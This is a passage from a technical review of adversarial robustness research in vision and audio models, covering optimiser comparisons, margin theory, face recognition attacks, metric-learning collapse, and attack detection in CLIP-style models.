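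Suppose the loss has two valleys, both shaped like an upside-down bell curve. One has a minimum of 0 and a width σ of 0.5, and the other has a minimum of 0.1 and a width of 2. Ordinary training would favour the first. But if the weights can move by 0.5 in the worst direction, the loss rises to 0.39 in the narrow valley and only to 0.13 in the wide one, so the new method favours the second.

Zheng and colleagues trained each network ten times. With a ResNet-18 variant, their method reduced the average error on clean test images from 5.02% to 3.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.31% to 21.51% on CIFAR-100. Training took about 1.8 times as long. They argue that flat regions also keep boundaries away from the training samples, and show this for a small network on a two-dimensional spiral. But they did not attack the networks or measure margins.

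Dongxian Wu and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial training in 2020. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the images and then the weights, in both cases to raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers developed independently, also computes the gradient at perturbed weights.

Flatness in the weights might help against changes to the image partly because changing the first layer's weights can have the same effect as changing the image. If the layer's weight matrix is W, changing the image x by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. A change to W of size ||Wδ||/||x|| can produce the same output for that image, so a network that tolerates every such change to W also tolerates the matching changes to the image. But training perturbs the weights once for a whole batch, while an attacker chooses a separate δ for every image.

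### Optimisers under attack

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW, Muon and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SGD follows the gradient of each batch, usually with momentum from earlier batches. AdamW scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon treats a layer's update as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1, so an update that would stretch one direction by 10 and another by 0.1 instead stretches both by about 1.

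Each network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 for networks trained against the same kind of attack. The first number in each cell is for the checkpoint that did best on validation images, and the second is for the network at the end of training. WRN stands for WideResNet and ViT for vision transformer.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
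|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | 45.8%, 41.7% | 39.6%, 38.6% | 43.9%, 43.7% | not tested |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1%, 37.2% | 42.5%, 41.4% | 46.7%, 43.8% | 46.1%, 46.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1%, 39.2% | 42.6%, 40.9% | 46.6%, 46.8% | not tested |
| ViT-B | 31.0%, 26.2% | 12.1%, 12.9% | 30.4%, 19.9% | 28.1%, 28.5% |
| ViT-L | 34.3%, 25.6% | 12.9%, 6.1% | 31.8%, 23.0% | not tested |

SAM was the only optimiser that consistently avoided robust overfitting. Yan and colleagues used it to train two architectures against each of four kinds of attack, giving eight networks. Accuracy under the attack used in training never fell by more than 0.12 points between the best checkpoint and the last, and it rose in six of the eight networks. Muon did best on the larger WideResNet but lost more than 10 points on ViT-B by the end. SAM computes two gradients per update, yet in the one case where they compared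 times, it took only 12% longer than Muon, probably because most of the computation went into generating the attacks.

These results are weaker evidence about which optimiser is best. Yan and colleagues give a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a rate that suits one optimiser can be far too high for another. The SGD results look weak compared with those of Xu and colleagues, whose WideResNet kept 53.2% accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training with PGD. Yan and colleagues also report AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10, but these match their main results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. The main attack is only one part of AutoAttack, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled. On ImageNet, where they tested 2,000 images, SGD's best checkpoint was more robust than Muon's (22.2% against 19.0%).

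Yan and colleagues also found that robust accuracy in the ResNet-18 variant fluctuated much more with SGD than with Muon during the first 35 epochs. The learning rate dropped after about 33 epochs, so large steps before then may explain the fluctuations. SGD still reached a higher peak when they trained this architecture against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 limits the sum of all pixel changes). The share of images that withstood every attack peaked at 40.4% with SGD and 39.3% with Muon, but by the end of training Muon was ahead, 37.8% to 35.1%.

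Yan and colleagues prove that Muon keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix below a ceiling, which would also limit the encoder's Lipschitz constant. With their settings, the ceiling is about 2,200 per layer, while the measured values were between 1 and 55 for every optimiser. Multiplying 2,200 across even three layers gives more than ten billion, which is far too loose a limit to guarantee that an image resists attack. The measured values don't explain the optimisers' robustness ranking either, because AdamW had the smallest values in the ResNet-18 variant but was the least robust there.

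None of these optimiser experiments measured both oscillation and the margins between classes. Yan and colleagues tracked accuracy, loss and singular values, so we can't tell from their results whether Muon's steadier accuracy came from steadier class positions. Xu and colleagues measured how boundaries moved for DyART, but they did so in input space and didn't track the distances between class means.

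### Which margin an optimiser reaches

Many boundaries can classify a training set perfectly, and the optimiser affects which one training approaches. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses the simplest case, a linear classifier with weight vector w trained on linearly separable data. Under gradient descent on a loss such as the exponential loss, w grows without limit, but its direction approaches the one that maximises the Euclidean distance between the boundary and the nearest sample. This distance is an input margin if the samples are images, and a feature margin if they are embeddings from a frozen encoder.

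On separable data, standard gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log T after T steps. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations approaches the same boundary, and therefore the same final margin, much faster, with an error of roughly 1/√T. They assume small enough steps and perturbations below the largest possible margin, so that the attacked data remain separable. To get the faster rate, the perturbation size must approach that margin as T grows.

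Other attacks change the destination. Suppose one class lies at (2, 1) and the other at (−2, −1). Gradient descent on clean data leads to the direction w = (2, 1), with a Euclidean margin of 2.24. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε succeeds once ε exceeds

(2w₁ + w₂) / (|w₁| + |w₂|)

which is 1.67 for this w. The classifier w = (1, 0) holds out until ε reaches 2. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 leads gradient descent to the direction (3, 1), which withstands 1.75, and training with ε = 1.5 leads to (1, 0).

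*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to a family of optimisers, again for linear classifiers, separable data and infinitely small steps. Each optimiser maximises the worst-case score on the training data divided by the size of w, but the definition of size depends on the optimiser. For sign descent, which resembles Adam and changes every weight by the same amount, the size is the largest absolute weight. For coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, it is the sum of the absolute weights. The table gives the largest ε that each resulting classifier withstands in the two-point example.

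| Optimiser | Clean training | Trained with ε = 0.5 | Trained with ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.67 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Sign descent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Coordinate descent does better here because the norm it uses for w matches the attack. It isn't always better on new data, though. Tsilivis and colleagues' bounds favour gradient descent, even against ℓ∞ attacks, when the label depends on many features but each sample contains only a few of them.

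### Margins in deep networks

For deep networks, the theorems concern a different kind of margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks whose output grows by a factor of cᵏ when all the weights grow by a factor of c. Networks with k layers and the common ReLU activation qualify if they have no biases or skip connections, which excludes ordinary ResNets. Once such a network classifies every training sample correctly, gradient descent tends to increase

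min over samples of y · f(x) / ||θ||ᵏ

where f(x) is the network's output, y is the label (1 or −1) and θ holds all the weights. This is a margin in parameter space. It compares the output with the size of the weights, and need not equal the distance from an image or an embedding to the boundary.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved a similar result for other optimisers, each with its own norm ||θ||. They assume infinitely small steps, which rules out the bouncing that a finite learning rate can cause. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Such a point may not have the largest margin, even among nearby points.

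In 2022, Lyu and Zhu extended this theory to adversarial training in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that training a homogeneous network on FGSM or PGD perturbations leads it towards a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on the adversarial examples. The perturbations are in input space, but this margin still measures outputs relative to the size of the weights. For deep linear networks trained on linearly separable data, they proved that the product of the weight matrices converges to the direction of the largest-margin classifier for the clean data.

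A network can have a large parameter margin and still have poor robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found settings in which every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks exist that classify the same training data correctly. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that a different activation function can avoid this problem when the data form well-separated clusters.

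## Face recognition, image search and vision-language models

A face recognition system has to handle people who weren't in its training data, so it compares embeddings directly instead of relying on a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Image search works in much the same way, and vision-language models compare the embedding of an image with embeddings of text.

### Matching by threshold

The system stores an embedding z₀ for each enrolled person. It accepts a new photograph with embedding z as that person if

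cos(z, z₀) > τ

where the left side is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and τ is a threshold. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes a common way to choose τ: compute the similarity of many pairs of images, and pick the value that only the desired share of non-matching pairs exceeds. This share is the false accept rate. At a rate of 0.1%, an impostor who may submit five ordinary photographs has at most about a 0.5% chance of matching a given person.

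Each person's class region is therefore a cone around the stored embedding. If τ is 0.3, the cone extends 73 degrees from its axis. If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, a classifier with one weight vector along each embedding would put the boundary 45 degrees from both. But under the threshold rule, an attacker gets a false match by turning one embedding 17 degrees towards the other. For unit-length embeddings, that is a distance of 0.30, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.30/L.

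The attacked embedding still lies in its own person's cone, so it matches both people. An embedding halfway between the two would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. The class regions overlap even without an attack, which can't happen when a classifier picks the highest score. A false match needs only one image, so all the other photographs of the two people can stay well separated, and so can their class means.

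### People the network has never seen

Training a face encoder usually involves a fixed list of people. The ArcFace loss adds a fixed margin to the angle between an embedding and the correct person's weight vector, so training has to bring the two closer together. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) notes that ArcFace applies this margin only to the correct class. The loss constrains the embeddings of people in the training set relative to their weight vectors, which the system doesn't use for matching afterwards. It doesn't guarantee a minimum angle between the embeddings of two people the network has never seen.

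Neural collapse often fails to carry over even to new images of known classes, which is a reason for caution. A typical face encoder also has too few dimensions for the class means of the people it was trained on to form a simplex. Xie and colleagues trained DVSP on 10,575 people, which would require 10,574 dimensions, but face embeddings often have 512.

A face recognition system's match threshold doesn't measure how well the system separates people. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* presents a modified loss that raised the threshold to between 0.3 and 0.4, and describes the result as stricter. But the threshold for a false accept rate of 0.1% is the similarity that 0.1% of pairs of photographs of different people exceed. If the threshold rises while the rate stays the same, the most similar of these pairs have become more similar. Whether the system separates people better depends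 on how much the similarity between photographs of the same person has also risen.

### Copying another image's embedding

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can make one image's embedding resemble almost any other's. They searched for a small change to a source image that minimised the distance between its embedding and that of a guide image. No pixel value could change by more than 10 out of 255. The attack didn't use class labels, yet the network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 random pairs, and to the source's class in none.

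In CaffeNet, an image classifier, the attack reduced the average distance to the guide's embedding to 12% of its original value, or to 32% with a limit of 5 instead of 10. The altered image often became the guide's nearest neighbour, closer than any other image of the guide's class. A system that matches images by distance would treat such a pair as near-duplicates.

The attack also worked on networks with random weights, where it reduced the distance to 26%. These networks had learned no class separation, so training that places classes too close together can't be the only reason embeddings are easy to move. The tested networks were undefended, and the attack was less reliable on handwritten digits and on a network adapted to a narrow set of images. Islam and colleagues used the same idea in their 2025 attack on a vision transformer.

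### Attacks on face recognition

The distance an attack moves an embedding doesn't determine whether the attack produces a match. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested visible patches designed to make one person match another. The table gives the average similarity before and after the patch was added, and the share of trials in which similarity to the target exceeded the threshold.

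| Encoder | Similarity to own identity | Similarity to target | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85% → 76% | 66% → 77% | 54% |
| FaceNet | 75% → 69% | 18% → 48% | 27% |

The patch raised similarity to the target by 30 points in FaceNet and only 11 in ResNet50, but it succeeded half as often in FaceNet. Before the attack, the similarity gap between a person's own identity and the target was 57 points in FaceNet and 19 in ResNet50. The wider gap probably helped FaceNet resist the patch, though the two encoders also differ in other ways.

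A stricter match threshold reduces successful attacks less than it reduces accidental matches. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) examined a system that alters faces so that they no longer match the original person, and found that attacking the input images could make the altered faces match again. When the attack used ArcFace's own gradients, ArcFace matched 21.9% of the faces at a false accept rate of one in 1,000 and 8.7% at one in 100,000. The stricter threshold therefore cut accidental matches by a factor of 100 but successful attacks by a factor of only about 2.5. The system's encoder had already been trained further on attacked faces before these tests.

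An attack's measured success also depends on how the system prepares the photograph. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) studies dodging attacks, which people can use to stop face recognition systems from identifying them in their own photographs. Most published tests resize the whole photograph or crop a box around the face, but deployed systems usually also locate the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotate and scale the face to fit a template.

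Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered photographs through both procedures. The success rate of MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of a stronger attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. MI-FGSM depends on fine pixel patterns, and shifting the sampling grid by half a pixel could reduce its success rate by up to 55.5 points. Taking the alignment into account when creating the perturbation restored most of the lost success, so the drop reflects a weakness in the attack rather than a robust encoder.

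Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that many studies had copied the same four thresholds, which were supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%. On whole photographs, the actual rate was 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder. To separate this error from the effect of alignment, they compared the cosines without any threshold.

### When training collapses

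Many image search systems learn with the triplet loss, which compares an anchor image A with a positive image P of the same class and a negative image N of another. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, define a triplet's hardness as

H = d(A, P) − d(A, N)

where d is the distance between embeddings of length one. The triplet loss is then max(0, H + γ), with γ = 0.2 in their experiments.

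If all the embeddings collapse to one point, H is zero and the loss is 0.2. A working encoder normally has a lower loss. But if an attack moves the anchor away from the positive and towards the negative until H is 0.5, the loss rises to 0.7. Collapsing would reduce it to 0.2, because the attacker could no longer move any embedding, but all the classes would then collide at the same point.

Zhou and Patel prevent this by limiting the hardness, H, of the attacked triplets. PGD raises H until it reaches a target, then stops. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CUB, a set of bird photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares several hardness targets. Recall@1 is the share of clean images whose nearest neighbour has the same class, and movement is how far an attack can push an embedding. The robustness score combines ten attacks, and higher values are meant to be better.

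| Target hardness | Recall@1 | Movement | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 53.9% | 1.762 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.000 | 29.7 |
| −0.1 | 36.8% | 0.633 | 33.8 |
| −0.2 | 37.8% | 0.850 | 31.2 |
| Rising from −0.2 towards 0 | 38.0% | 0.783 | 32.4 |

The network with a target of zero collapsed, which is consistent with the loss values. A triplet with H = 0 has a loss of 0.2, the same as in a collapsed network, so keeping the classes apart doesn't lower the loss on triplets that reach the target. At H = −0.1, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would double it. Average hardness isn't the only factor, because training also collapsed with some targets that averaged −0.085 but varied widely. A minority of very hard triplets may be enough to cause collapse.

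The collapsed network's robustness score is almost as high as those of the working networks because attacks can't move its embeddings. Its recall on clean images reveals the failure. Lysikova and colleagues' collapsed speech detectors had the same misleading advantage in robustness.

The rising target makes attacks weak early in training, when the loss is high, and stronger as the loss falls. Zhou and Patel combined it with a term that keeps an anchor closer to its attacked copy than to the positive image. This usually improved the robustness score, but they acknowledge that it also made collapse more likely.

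### Stronger attacks without complete collapse

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, argued that Zhou and Patel avoided collapse by using weak attacks. Their own method alternates between attacking the anchor and attacking the other two images. It detects an approaching collapse with a version of hardness that gives more weight to images near the anchor, and it limits the attack when this measure reaches zero. This safeguard raised Recall@1 on CUB from 0.8% to 34.9%.

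The table gives Recall@1 on clean images, followed by the robustness score. ACT, a defence from 2021, trains on attacks that pull positive and negative images together.

| Data set | Undefended | ACT | Zhou and Patel | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 53.9%, 3.8 | 27.5%, 33.9 | 34.9%, 36.0 | 34.9%, 38.6 |
| Cars | 62.5%, 3.6 | 43.4%, 38.6 | 60.2%, 46.0 | 60.7%, 47.7 |
| Online products | 62.9%, 4.0 | 47.5%, 50.8 | 46.8%, 61.6 | 48.3%, 62.4 |

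Tian and colleagues improved the overall score on all three data sets while using half as many attack steps in training. One of the ten attacks moves a query image towards its nearest neighbour from another class, which closely resembles a false match. Under this attack, Zhou and Patel's networks had higher recall on birds (27.3% against 22.6%) and cars (46.0% against 36.9%).

The newer networks also placed their embeddings closer together. On CUB, the average distance was 0.287 between classes and 0.226 within them, while two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart. An attack could move an embedding by 0.16, which is more than half the average distance between classes, though much less than the 1.76 for the undefended network.

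Tian and colleagues proposed a new robustness score that leaves out the movement measure, which removes one way that collapse could raise the score. They also left out an attack that increases the cosine similarity of two images, arguing that the networks learned from Euclidean distances. However, for embeddings of length one, Euclidean distance depends only on the angle, so it ranks pairs the same way as cosine similarity. Under this attack, cosine similarity on CUB reached 0.97 for their network, 0.75 for Zhou and Patel's and 0.47 for ACT. Leaving out the attack therefore hides some of the evidence that the embeddings have crowded together.

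### Classes defined by text

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model predicts the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The text embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear classifier, so the feature margin has the same formula as before.

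Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the cat prompt and 0.24 with the dog prompt, and the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other. The text embeddings are then 0.63 apart, and the feature margin is 0.04/0.63, or about 0.06. Adding a prompt for another class can reduce this margin but can't increase it. The same image can be more or less vulnerable depending on which classes the user lists, even with the same encoders.

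### Directions that clean images rarely use

Su and colleagues found that attacks moved embeddings close to the direction of another class's mean. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite effect in vision-language models, where attacks push embeddings into directions that clean images rarely use. Clean embeddings vary mostly along a few main directions. In a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the embeddings of attacked ImageNet photographs had more of their variation outside those directions, but clean and attacked embeddings also differed strongly along the first 20 main directions.

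GeoDetect uses this to detect attacks. One version measures an embedding's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. For attacks on the CLIP image encoder with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a random attacked ImageNet photograph had a larger average distance than a random clean one 99.65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also offer a proof that attacked embeddings are farther from random clean ones on average, but lying outside the usual directions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10. A point at one end is 10 from the others on average. If an attack moves it to the middle and 1 unit off the line, its average distance falls to about 5.2.

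The measurements have exceptions too. ALBEF and TCL combine image and text embeddings in a further encoder. When attacks targeted the combined embedding, the nearest-neighbour distance of the image embedding barely distinguished attacked images from clean ones for ALBEF on ImageNet (51.9%). The figure for TCL on one image search data set was 32.9%, meaning that attacked images usually had closer neighbours than clean ones.

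An attacker who knows about the detector can also avoid unusual directions. On the same data set, attacks designed to keep the nearest-neighbour distance small reduced detection from 100% to 61.2% for a CLIP vision transformer and from 99.8% to 51.4% for ALBEF. Another of GeoDetect's scores often held up better, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues cite it in describing the method as robust, but it fell from 99.4% to 31.6% for the CLIP transformer when the attack targeted it. If these attacks still fooled the models, adversarial examples commonly leave the usual directions but don't have to.

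### How both findings can hold

Su and colleagues attacked the predictions of small classifiers with collapsed classes and mainly compared average directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked the embeddings of large vision-language models and measured individual distances. Both papers' descriptions can fit the same embedding. Suppose the dog mean is (3, 0) and clean dogs have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the vertical direction. An attacked cat at (3, 0.3) is only 6 degrees from the dog mean but 30 standard deviations above it.

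The attacker's goal also affects where the altered image's embedding ends up. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that PGD moved a classifier's representations closer to the wrong class, which agrees with Su and colleagues. Sabour and colleagues compared an older attack, designed only to cause a wrong label, with their own, which matches an image's embedding to that of a guide image. Embeddings from their attack looked typical of the natural images around the guide, while those from the label attack did not. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings might therefore miss the embedding-matching attack, which is the most useful for causing a false match.

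### Adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language models

Developers can train the model to resist attacks instead of trying to detect them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe methods that learn new prompts aligned with the embeddings of attacked images. If the image encoder stays fixed, these prompts move the class boundaries, but an attack can still move the image embedding just as far.

Other methods retrain the image encoder. One of them aligns the model's outputs for attacked images with those of the original model, to preserve its ability to classify images with prompts it wasn't fine-tuned on. This fixed reference also discourages embedding collapse, because an encoder that mapped every image to one point couldn't match the original model's varied outputs. Ideally, the classes would stay where they were and attacks would move embeddings less, so robustness would improve without wider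 gaps between classes.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often reduces ordinary performance. A gain in robust accuracy wouldn't show whether the classes had moved apart, because it can also come from new prompts or from attacks moving the embeddings less. Distinguishing these causes would require measuring the image and text embeddings before and after fine-tuning.

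### A test with bird sounds

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on embeddings with attacks on predictions. They trained two networks to identify birds from spectrograms, which show how the strength of each sound frequency changes over time. ConvNeXt had an ordinary classifier, while AudioProtoPNet compared parts of each embedding with learned examples called prototypes.

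In two-dimensional UMAP plots of five species, attacks on the embeddings destroyed the clusters, while attacks on the predictions left some of them partly intact. The prediction attacks nevertheless damaged classification more. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, ConvNeXt's robustness score, where 1 means no loss of performance, was 0.60 under the embedding attack and 0.02 under the prediction attack. The prediction attack therefore seems to have moved sounds across class boundaries without making the classes fully overlap, though UMAP has the same limits as t-SNE.

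Heinrich and colleagues then tried adversarial training with each kind of attack. Training against prediction attacks worked better, even against attacks on the embedding. At a limit of 0.05, training against prediction attacks raised AudioProtoPNet's score under the embedding attack from 0.02 to 0.56, while training against embedding attacks raised it to 0.09. None of the networks withstood prediction attacks of that size.

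Performance on clean recordings also improved, although adversarial training usually reduces it. Training against prediction attacks raised the average precision score across seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. The training recordings mostly featured one bird close to the microphone, while the test recordings contained background noise and overlapping calls. In the plots, species that formed separate clusters in the training data overlapped considerably in the test data, even without an attack.

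Training on perturbed sounds may have prepared the networks for this difference. But the method also perturbed the weights, and the ordinary networks were trained with neither, so the comparison can't show which one helped. The gains tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more. The rank correlation was 0.75 for networks trained against embedding attacks and 0.43 for those trained against prediction attacks, but with seven test sets, either could be due to chance.
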